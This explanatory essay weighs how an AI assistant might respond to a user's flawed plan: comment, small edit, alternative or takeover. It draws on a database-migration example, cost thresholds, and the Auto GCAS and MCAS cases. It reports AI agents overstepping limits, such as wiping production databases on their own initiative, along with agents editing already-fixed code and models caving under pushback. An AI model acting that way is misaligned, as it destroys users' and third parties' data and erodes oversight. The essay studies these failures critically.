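# How an AI assistant should correct a user's flawed plan: smallest edit, alternative or takeover

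## The choice an assistant faces when a plan looks wrong

Users now give AI assistants plans as well as questions, and sometimes the assistant judges that a plan's steps are unsafe or unlikely to work. It can point out the fault and leave the plan alone, repair the plan with a small change, offer a different plan, or replace the user's decision with its own. Researchers who built advice-giving programs were already working on versions of this choice in the 1980s. A *plan* here means the steps a user intends to take, or has asked the assistant to take, towards a goal. A *correction* is any response, however slight or drastic, meant to stop a flawed plan from failing or doing harm.

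Take the owner of a small online shop who wants to move the table of customer orders from an old database server to a new one. The owner gives the assistant five steps:

1. E: export the table to a file.
2. D: delete the old table.
3. I: import the file to the new server.
4. C: check the copy.
5. S: switch the application over to the new server.

Each of these steps belongs in an ordinary migration, but they are in the wrong order. When step D runs, the only other copy of the orders is an export file that nobody has verified. If the export stopped halfway, the owner finds out at step C, when the original is gone and only the faulty file is left to compare the copy with.

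### Four responses to the same plan

The lightest response is a comment. The assistant points out that step 2 deletes the old table before anyone has checked the copy, then waits without changing the plan. The owner still makes every decision and can go ahead anyway, which is called an *override*. A mistaken comment does little harm. If the owner has a tested backup on another machine, for example, explaining that might take half a minute. But even a correct comment can fail to prevent the deletion, because the plan is unchanged and an owner in a hurry may run it.

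The assistant can instead move one step, putting D after C so that the order becomes E, I, C, D, S. The owner then has to read the moved line and approve the new order. A *smallest edit* (or minimal edit) is the change that makes a plan acceptable while departing least from it under a stated measure, and the measured distance between the original and edited plans is the *deviation*. Moving D to the very end, which gives E, I, C, S, D, also puts the check before the deletion. It has the added benefit that the application never points at a deleted table, but D moves three places instead of two. The measure needs to be stated because there are several ways to count such distances, and they can rank the same edits differently.

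A small edit can still be wrong. Suppose the assistant assumed the shop would be closed during the move, but it stays open. Under the original plan, new orders start failing as soon as the old table is deleted, and somebody will probably notice. Under E, I, C, D, S, the old table keeps accepting orders throughout the import and the check, and D then deletes them, so the edit fixes one loss but makes another larger.

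Small corrections are appealing partly because people can check them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use *over-editing* to mean fixing code in a way that works but changes more than the flaw required. They had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the cases with a clear majority, the developers found the repair with less excess change easier to review. The repairs were to short Python functions with planted bugs, each with a known fix of one or two lines, whereas few plans have a known correction to compare against.

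A different method may suit the owner better. With live replication, the new server copies the table and then keeps copying each change as it arrives, while the shop stays open. Once the two servers match, the owner switches the application over and can delete the old table later. An *alternative* is a different plan or goal that the user may accept or refuse. The owner has much more to read before deciding, since replication has its own settings, permissions and ways of failing. For example, a row deleted by accident on the old server also disappears from the new one. If the assistant has misjudged the situation, an owner who refuses the alternative has lost some reading time, while one who accepts it has given up a plan they understood for one they may not understand.

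Coding agents routinely offer options of this sort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped most often to present a choice between approaches (35%). Stops to get approval before an action made up 11%. These percentages are rough because Claude itself categorized the reasons.

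The last possibility is a *takeover*, in which the assistant replaces the user's decision with its own and acts on it. Here, the assistant writes and runs its own migration, choosing the order and timing, without the owner's approval, and reports afterwards. If its judgment is sound, this saves the table even when the owner would have skimmed past the comment, but a mistaken takeover can destroy anything the assistant's credentials reach.

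Such losses do occur. Tom's Guide's *I guessed instead of verifying* describes an agent running on Claude that hit mismatched credentials in a test environment, decided on its own to fix them, and wiped a company's production database in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page lists a developer's report from July 2026 of a Claude Opus 5 agent that reset a live database while repairing a personal project's schema on its own. These cases show how much damage a takeover can do, but we can't use them to estimate how often takeovers go badly, because an agent that quietly fixed the problem would be unlikely to make the news.

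### Who decides, and how much changes

Acting without asking is not always a takeover. If an owner tells the assistant to handle the import however it likes, the assistant can choose a file format or a batch size without replacing anyone's decision. The *scope of autonomy* is the set of sub-goals, side effects and decisions that the user has agreed to leave to the assistant. Deleting the old table early because the disk was filling up would probably fall outside that scope.

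Researchers have long graded how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment from a distance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels and name each after the role left to the user:

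- An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can edit the agent's plan or take the work back at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no way to edit the result directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs a green light.
- An observer can watch.

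Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action.

A scale like this measures who decides, but not how much the correction changes. An assistant that swaps two steps without telling the owner has carried out a takeover, even though the change is tiny. If it instead proposes rebuilding the owner's whole system and waits for an answer, the correction is enormous but the owner still decides.

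Real cases also mix the responses. Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning, lost a database while using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" recording what exists. Claude advised keeping a new project separate from the existing course platform, but Grigorev wanted to save money and overrode the advice. The state file was on an old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the new resources and leave production alone. Then Grigorev brought the old state file across, and Claude unpacked it into the working folder. Claude proposed running a single `terraform destroy` instead of deleting items one at a time,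 and Grigorev agreed. The state file now described the live platform, so the command deleted the platform and its nightly backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a hidden copy and made it available about a day later.

Grigorev had refused a sound comment and then accepted a disastrous alternative, though it is not entirely clear that the decision was his. He says he approved it himself and does not blame Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the agent issued the destroy command because the state file led it to, and mentions no approval. If Grigorev's version is right, the assistant did ask, but asking did not help because he had the wrong idea of what the command would delete.

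### Steps, beliefs and goals

Grigorev believed the state file listed only duplicates, and deleting everything in such a file is routine, so the command was reasonable. The fault in the shop owner's plan is in the order of its steps rather than in a belief behind them, and moving D fixes it. Flaws in a plan's steps are the easiest kind to fix with a small edit.

Suppose the owner put D second because they believe that the old server's nightly backup will survive the deletion. Grigorev believed something very similar, and learned only afterwards that deleting a managed database on Amazon's service also deletes its backups. Moving D saves the table tonight, but the owner still holds the belief and will rely on it in the next plan. Pollack, in *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, objected that earlier systems assumed the person asking and the system answering had identical beliefs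 about the actions available. On that assumption, a plan based on a mistake is hard even to recognise, because the system looks for a plan that makes sense given its own beliefs.

Quilici, Dyer and Flowers, in *Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions*, sort such mistakes into beliefs about when a plan applies, what it requires and what effects it has. The owner's belief about backups is about effects. In their account, a cooperative answer corrects both the belief and whatever led to it. In their example, a Unix user who cannot remove a file concludes that one must own the directory containing it. The advisor replies that removal needs write permission on the directory and that ownership matters only for someone who lacks that permission, so the user learns both the real condition and how ownership got confused with it.

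The problem may instead be the goal. Perhaps the owner is moving the table to a new server because the shop is slow every evening, but a badly written query is causing the slowness. Then even a flawless migration would leave the shop slow. Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, in *Living Up to Expectations*, distinguish the stated goal of a request from the intended goal behind it. A student who asks how to drop a course probably intends to avoid failing it. If the university will record a failing withdrawal anyway, an answer that explains only how to drop the course is true but misleading.

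van Beek, in *A Model For Generating Better Explanations*, turned this into an order of checks. The program asks whether the plan can run at all, then whether it achieves the intended goal, then whether it conflicts with larger goals such as getting a degree, and last whether something better exists. Two invented students put the same question to the test version, whether they could drop course 577. The program told one that dropping it would not prevent a failing mark. It told the other that dropping would work, but that taking an "incomplete" would avoid the failing mark and also help towards credit for the course. So the same words from a user can carry different faults, depending on circumstances the user has not mentioned.

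Both of these papers assume that the system already knows the intended goal. An assistant talking to the shop owner usually has to guess it or ask. But van Beek, Cohen and Schmidt (1993) point out in *From plan critiquing to clarification dialogue for cooperative response generation* that if every plan the user might have in mind has the same fault, the system can respond without finding out which one it is. Whether the owner wants a cheaper server or a faster one, deleting before checking puts the orders at risk. Finer classifications exist, such as the sixteen ways to construct a plan badly in Calistri's 1990 doctoral dissertation, but sorting faults into faulty steps, beliefs and goals is enough to show which ones can be fixed by moving a step.

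### Whose loss it is

The table in the example holds other people's orders, so a failed export would hurt customers who never agreed to the risk. If it held the owner's holiday photographs, the owner could fairly choose to take that risk. Grigorev's database also held other people's data, in the form of coursework that students had submitted. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people whose instructions Anthropic's model should follow from third parties whose interests it should also weigh, and recognises a user's right to decide things within their own purview.

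All of this assumes the user would want to hear about the fault. Someone who asks for help destroying an employer's records before an audit may have the steps in the wrong order, but correcting the order would make the harm more likely. In that case the assistant has to decide whether to refuse, which is a separate subject from correction.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on corrections comes from coding assistants, shared control and clinical software, probably because each can record what the person was about to do and what happened after the machine stepped in. Ordinary conversations about plans rarely produce such records. In *shared control*, a person and a machine jointly determine the movement of a vehicle, robot or other device. It often relies on a *safety filter*, software that passes safe actions unchanged and alters unsafe ones, usually as little as possible.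 Clinical software includes *critiquing systems*, which comment on a clinician's existing plan instead of offering their own first, and *hard stops*, alerts that block an action until the user changes it or obtains an exception.

The time a user has to consider a correction varies enormously. A programmer can leave a proposed change overnight, while a clinician usually sees an alert in the middle of placing an order, with a patient waiting. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) uses simulations in which each step lasts 0.1 seconds, too short for anyone to approve corrections one action at a time. Its system instead suggests a different goal, such as fetching the brown bowl when it predicts it will drop the red one, which a person has time to accept or refuse.

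Mistakes are also easier to undo in some of these settings. Programmers keep old versions of their code and can usually go back. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, in traffic that was nearly half software engineering. But Claude made those classifications too, judging each action in isolation, and software work includes actions that may be irreversible, such as deleting an unverified table. A robot arm cannot undo a collision, and a clinician can cancel a prescription only until the patient takes the drug. The people harmed also differ. A bad code change wastes the programmer's time and may then affect everyone who uses the program, a steering error endangers the driver and whoever is in the way, and a wrong dose harms a patient who didn't write the order or see the alert.

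## Judging the plan and choosing how strongly to respond

An assistant has to judge whether a plan is flawed before it can choose between a comment and a takeover. It can err by going along with a plan that will fail or by objecting to one that would have worked. These mistakes cause different harms, which largely determine how sure the assistant should be before it steps in.

### How often models challenge a flawed plan

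Language models still miss many flaws when nobody tells them to look for any. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise, and the models detected the flaw 52% of the time on average. A model that detected the flaw could usually locate it and choose a sensible response, so most failures came from not detecting it.

Models catch many more flaws when told to look for them. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), 15 models seldom challenged flawed premises on their own. When the prompt told them to look for errors, GPT-4.1 caught 73.2%, o4-mini 74.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 77.9%. Those models are old, but the *RPCBench* result suggests that newer ones also fail to challenge flaws when nobody asks them to check. The shop owner would probably get a better check by asking whether the five steps are safe than by pasting them in and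 asking for the commands.

When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that someone has already fixed, the request rests on a false premise. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the correct fixes, and then gave the reports to agents as if the bugs were still there, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents changed working code in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model, even though the project's history showed the fix. Often they never tried to reproduce the bug. Some found that it was already fixed and edited the code anyway.

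The wording of the instructions made a big difference. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug before addressing it lowered that to 47.5%, but telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or abstain raised it to 88.5%. Increasing thinking time from the lowest setting to the highest only moved the figure from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents needed to be told that doing nothing could count as success.

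But that instruction also made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to leave code alone when it still needed work. In another 150 cases, a weaker model had already patched the bug, but wrongly or only in part. GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in about 77% of these cases with the bare report, and in about 94% with the option to abstain. The option did not reduce its success on bugs that nobody had touched, so a patch that only looked like a fix seems to have been enough to mislead it.

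### When the user has an opinion

People who bring a plan usually think it is a good one, and often give reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested how this affects models by adding a wrong answer to each problem, worded as the user's own view. The models' scores fell on average by 7%, 11% or 34% relative to their scores without the suggestion, depending on how it was presented. Even DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which did very well on the plain problems, became highly vulnerable when a persuasive, machine-written justification came with the wrong answer.

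An assistant that objects to a plan may back down when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment with ten models and seven tasks in which asking only "are you sure?" changed the answer 46% of the time. Some of those changes may have been improvements. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether a model caves or corrects itself under pushback depends on how long its reply is allowed to be, and a challenge that contains no information can be useful feedback if the model has room to reason. So if a user answers a warning with "I'm pretty sure it's fine", the assistant might reconsider the plan or just retract the warning, and the user would have trouble telling which.

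Researchers have tried to train this deference out of models, but the training can easily go too far. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates wrongly agreeing with a user from wrongly disagreeing with one, as when the user correctly says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 5. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured something close to the second mistake. In its experiment, a simulated user hesitantly offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting the user accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these valid corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which targets the reasoning instead, accepted 64.8 to 79.6% and still resisted wrong suggestions, so reducing deference doesn't have to make models reject as many valid corrections.

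There is less evidence on how often assistants object to sound plans in real work. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' replies to review comments that AI agents had left on their code. In 67 discussions, developers rejected a suggestion as incorrect, nearly always because it was factually wrong or flagged a problem that didn't exist. One agent warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build, but the steps had never been there. In another 112 discussions, developers replied that the code was intentional, often for reasons specific to the project. These counts show why people reject objections, but they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. They suggest that an assistant can reason correctly and still object to a sound plan because the user knows something it doesn't.

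### The expected-cost rule

With judgement this unreliable, the assistant needs a way to act on a suspicion. Suppose it thinks the plan is flawed with probability p. An uncorrected flaw costs H, and intervening against a sound plan costs C. If the assistant does nothing, the expected cost is pH. If it intervenes, and the intervention always repairs a real flaw, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Intervening is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

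p > C / (H + C)

If losing the shop's orders does 100 units of harm and a needless comment does 5, through reading time and irritation, the threshold for commenting is 5/105, or about 0.05. The assistant should therefore speak up even if it thinks there is only a one-in-twenty chance of a flaw. A needless takeover does more harm because it might undo work or break something the owner had arranged for a reason. If that harm is 50 units, the threshold for taking over is 50/150, or about 0.33. When the probability of a flaw is 0.2, the assistant should comment and leave the migration alone.

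The threshold also depends on how bad the flaw is. If the owner has a tested backup that reduces the loss from a failed migration to 10, the threshold rises to 0.33 for a comment and 0.83 for a takeover.

These numbers are invented, and an assistant can rarely estimate the real values well. C is especially easy to underestimate, because part of the harm from a needless warning comes later, when the user gives the next one less attention. The rule also assumes that every intervention works, which is a poor assumption for comments.

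### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a more general version in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper's test case was LookOut, a program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

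Horvitz starts with four outcomes. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and in each case the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility between zero and one. The expected utilities of acting and of not acting, plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, form two straight lines that cross at a threshold, p*. The program should act only when the probability is above p*. The simple rule above is the same calculation, where H is the utility lost by not acting when action is needed and C is the utility lost by acting when it isn't.

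Asking adds a third line. A question is less annoying than automatically filling in the calendar if the user doesn't want an appointment, but slightly worse if they do. This typically produces two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. LookOut users could set both thresholds.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold for acting should rise. If the user is in a rush, failing to provide a wanted service does more harm, so the threshold falls. Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

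LookOut estimated what the user wanted, whereas an assistant correcting a plan has to estimate whether the plan will work, and the user may be wrong about that. Asking the user is useful when they know the missing fact. The shop owner, for example, knows whether the shop will stay open during the migration. But asking does little good when the user is wrong about the fact that matters, as Grigorev was about the state file.

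How much a comment is worth therefore depends on the chance that it changes what the user does. Keep the earlier costs, with H at 100, a needless comment at 5 and a needless takeover at 50, and suppose that a takeover always works but a comment works only if the user heeds it. Comparing the expected costs of all three options gives these ranges:

| Chance that the user heeds a comment | Comment when p is | Take over when p is |
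|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | above 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.09 to 0.47 | above 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.05 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |

If the user will almost certainly listen, a takeover makes sense only when the assistant is at least 90% sure. If the user can't respond, comments are useless and the takeover threshold drops back to a third. Even when the calculation favours a takeover, whether the assistant has the authority to do it is a separate question.

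### When most alarms are false

The p in these calculations is the probability that a plan is flawed after the assistant has checked it, and it can be low even when the check is good. Suppose 1% of plans are flawed, and a check flags 95% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it flags 95 of the 100 flawed ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged plans are flawed. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through the same figures for software that detects AI-written essays. If half of the essays were AI-written, 95% of those the software flagged would be AI-written.

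Under the assumptions above, an alarm that is right 16% of the time is enough to justify a comment but far from enough to justify a takeover. Its low accuracy is also a reason to word the comment as a doubt, because people are bad at discounting unreliable alarms themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. When 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it, and even expert clinicians find such judgements difficult.

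The proportion of flawed plans varies widely between kinds of work. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a finding that duplicates can make up to 49% of all bug reports, so an agent that checks whether a reported bug still exists will often be right to stop. An assistant that reviews every routine command a careful programmer types will encounter a much lower proportion of flawed ones.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluates NASA software that takes control of a light aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, the system prevented 98.5% of collisions. The researchers also ran its detection software on records of 8,241 real Cessna 172 flight segments, about 3,377 hours of flying, and found that it would have activated at least once in 34% of the segments. Many of these activations came near runways,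 where aircraft are supposed to be close to the ground. The researchers had to reconstruct each aircraft's attitude from position broadcasts sent about once a second, which probably added some errors, but they still judged this version "quite nuisance-prone" and in need of further tuning.

### A takeover that pilots accept

Since 2014, the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried similar but better-tuned software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

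Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why that wasn't enough: false alarms reduced pilots' trust, a pilot could misread a warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond. The last problem is common in fighters because hard turns drain blood from the brain. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, cite a figure of 28 seconds for the total incapacitation after such a blackout.

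*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's magazine, describes one of these blackouts. A student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, kept calling "Two recover" over the radio. The comment was correct, but the student was unconscious and couldn't hear it. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a 5 g climb.

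The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. Its designers gave it three requirements in strict order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
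3. Prevent collisions.

Putting the system's main purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it can't protect them if it annoys them into doing so. Hook and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pilots learned to ignore ground warnings, or disabled them, because of false activations. Under the cost rule, the harm from a needless takeover therefore includes both the spoiled manoeuvre and the possible loss of protection on every later flight.

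The developers therefore had to find out how late a takeover must come for pilots not to mind it. Lyons and colleagues describe test flights in which pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at their own limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. After the comfort limit, a short interval remains in which the hardest possible recovery would still avoid the ground. The developers call this interval the "nuisance budget", and Auto GCAS has to act within it.

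The recovery also has to be strong. Altunkaya and Ozkol note that a gentle automatic pull-up feels unnecessary to pilots, who know they could have waited longer and pulled harder. They define a "nuisance-free" takeover as one that uses the maximum allowable command and passes as close to the ground as the safety margin permits. This is a large correction by any measure of the control input, but it remains acceptable because it is rare and short.

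Waiting until the last moment also gives stronger evidence that intervention is needed. Pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, but hardly any keep diving past the point where they would normally pull up, so when one does, something is almost certainly wrong.

Shapiro reports that the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Israel is now buying it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). These counts of saves don't include needless activations, but the 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked that two chevrons on the display move together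 as an activation approaches, and that the recovery is the one pilots already learn in training. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could trust the system too much and use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

### A takeover that pilots could not stop

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner took control on much weaker evidence. It automatically pushed the nose down to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. It could activate on data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

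This happened twice. Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after six minutes in March 2019, killing all 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) records. The pilots' plan to keep climbing was sound both times, but according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, faulty data from one sensor led MCAS to force the aircraft into repeated dives that the pilots eventually could not pull out of.

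*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the sensor on the Lion Air jet was a miscalibrated replacement. A true reading would have meant danger, but airliners are seldom in that position, so a rare sensor fault can easily be as likely as a real emergency. A second sensor would have helped to tell the two apart, but repeated readings from the first could not, because a miscalibrated sensor keeps producing the same error. The harms were also far from the 50 and 100 used above. Pushing an airliner's nose down soon after takeoff can kill everyone on board, and when a needless intervention does as much harm as the flaw it was meant to fix, the threshold rises to one half.

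The pilots were supposed to be the safeguard, and AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing followed official guidance that they would respond within three seconds. Courthouse News gives the assumed time as four seconds and reports that pilots in Boeing's simulator tests took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation. The crews also had little chance of recognising that MCAS had activated. The Phnom Penh Post quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that neither the flight manual nor the crew training included information about MCAS, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it.

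MCAS was one of several causes. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash lists nine main contributing factors, which include weak regulatory oversight, maintenance lapses and poor crew coordination, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). But several of the other factors mattered only because the software could act on one bad reading and keep acting. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the US regulator required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service.

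### When a takeover is defensible

The two aircraft systems differ on most of the quantities in the cost rule, and each quantity suggests a condition for taking over.

An assistant should take over only when there is too little time for a milder response. If the user can read a comment and act on it, a comment does nearly as much good as a takeover, with far fewer drawbacks. The F-16 student was unconscious and had less than four seconds, but someone planning a database migration usually has hours.

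The harm that a takeover prevents should be severe and irreversible, because severity and irreversibility make H large. Taking over to prevent a mistake the user could undo tomorrow is hard to justify, even when the assistant is fairly sure it is right.

The evidence has to be good and come from more than one source that could fail independently. Current assistants look weak on this condition. Models that detect about half of flawed premises, and score lower when a user suggests a wrong answer, are not as reliable as Auto GCAS was in 1,670 test recoveries. An assistant that rereads the same ambiguous instruction five times also still has only one source, much like MCAS with its one sensor. Checking the state of the server would give it a second.

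The user should be able to regain control quickly, which keeps C small. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, and the pilot can override it at any point. But an override helps only if the user knows the system exists, can see it acting, and has time to work out what to do. The MAX pilots, for example, had an aircraft manual that left out MCAS.

Most plans that people bring to an assistant fail the first condition, so a comment or a question is the better choice. But suppose the shop owner starts the five-step migration as an automatic script and goes to bed, leaving the assistant to watch it. The export stops halfway, the file is much smaller than the table, and the row counts don't match. The script will delete the old table in two minutes, and the owner isn't answering messages. Here the assistant has good reason to pause the script before the deletion and leave a note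 explaining why. If it has misread the situation, the owner loses a night and can restart the script in the morning. Writing and running a new migration before the owner wakes up would be a much larger takeover, and it isn't urgent once the script is paused.

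## Measuring and finding the smallest change

Pausing the script protects the orders for one night, but the owner still needs a plan that works. To offer the smallest edit that makes the plan safe, the assistant has to measure how far one plan is from another, and even for a five-step plan, which correction is smallest depends on which reasonable measure it uses.

### Several distances for one plan

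The owner planned to export (E), delete (D), import (I), check (C) and switch over (S), in that order. In a safe order, the import comes after the export, the check comes after the import, and both the deletion and the switch-over come after the check. Only two of the 120 possible orders meet these conditions: E, I, C, D, S and E, I, C, S, D. The assistant could also keep the original order and add a verified backup (B) just before the deletion, or drop the deletion and keep the old table.

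There are at least three simple ways to count how much each of these changes:

- Set difference counts the steps that appear in one plan but not the other, and ignores their order. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, proposed it for comparing a repaired plan with the old one.
- Sequence edits are the steps that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one list into the other. Moving a step costs two edits, however far it goes.
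- Adjacent swaps count how often neighbouring steps have to trade places. This only works when both plans contain the same steps.

| Correction | New plan | Set difference | Sequence edits | Adjacent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete just after the check | E, I, C, D, S | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete at the end | E, I, C, S, D | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Back up before deleting | E, B, D, I, C, S | 1 | 1 | undefined |
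| Never delete | E, I, C, S | 1 | 1 | undefined |

An assistant that minimises sequence edits would insert the backup or drop the deletion. One that minimises set difference would move the deletion, but could put it in either of the two safe places. One that minimises adjacent swaps would move it to just after the check.

Set difference works poorly here because it ignores the order of the steps, which is the owner's only mistake. A plan that deletes the table before exporting it is also at distance 0 from the original. Patrón and Birch (2009) object to the measure for this reason in *Plan proximity*. They find the longest sequence of steps that two plans share in the same order, allowing gaps, which is also how the programming tool `diff` compares files. Then they count the leftover steps in both plans and divide by the total number of steps in both. The plans A, B and B, A are identical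 by set difference but score 0.5 by this method. Moving D leaves over one step in each five-step plan, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2.

Patrón and Birch also compare where the plans lead. They list the facts that could be true at the end, count how many differ, and divide by the length of the list. Their overall measure of similarity is:

proximity = 1 − α × (plan difference) − (1 − α) × (state difference)

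The weight α is normally 0.5. Suppose the list has five facts: whether the old table exists, the new server has the orders, the copy has passed its check, the application uses the new server, and a separate backup exists. Moving D leads to the final state the owner wanted, so its proximity is 0.90. Never deleting the table scores 0.84 and adding a backup scores 0.85, because each changes one fact out of five. But if the list has 50 facts and the extra 45 never change, those two scores rise to 0.93 and 0.94, above the 0.90 for moving D. Whoever writes the list of facts can therefore strongly influence which edit counts as smallest.

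The two places for D also differ in safety. If D runs just after the check and the switch-over then fails, the application can't go back to the old table, and the shop is down until somebody fixes the new server. With D at the end, the old table is still there if the switch-over fails. But the riskier order is the smaller edit when measured in adjacent swaps, and it is only one swap away from E, I, D, C, S, which deletes the table before the check. In general, a search that starts from an unsafe plan and stops at the nearest safe one tends to find a plan that is only just safe, since plans with more room for error are usually further away.

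### Counting changes in code

Researchers have tested measures of edit size most carefully on code, where they can run a repair to see whether it works. They usually start from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting, then count these edits in tokens, which are a program's names, keywords, operators and punctuation marks. Renaming a long variable in one place then counts as one edit, as does changing `<` to `<=`. They divide the count by the number of tokens in the longer version, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

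A large distance might only mean that the program had a large fault. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues subtract the size of a known fix. If C is the flawed program, G the known fix, M the model's repair and d the token edit distance, then:

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If a flawed function has 50 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, the fix has a distance of 1/50, or 0.02. A model that replaces that token and nine others has a distance of 10/50, or 0.20, so its excess over the known fix is 0.18. If the model instead fixes the one token and adds 50 new ones, the distance is 51/100 and the excess is 0.49. Adding 100 new tokens gives a distance of 101/150 and an excess of about 0.65. The score rises more slowly as the repair grows, so it understates the difference between a large repair and a much larger one.

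The known fixes undo the bugs that Zhu and colleagues planted, so nearly all are tiny. Half change one token and 91.8% change at most two, in functions that average 110 tokens. But undoing the planted bug isn't always the shortest repair. When the researchers trained small models to make minimal edits and tested them on new kinds of bug, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the known fix, which makes their excess negative.

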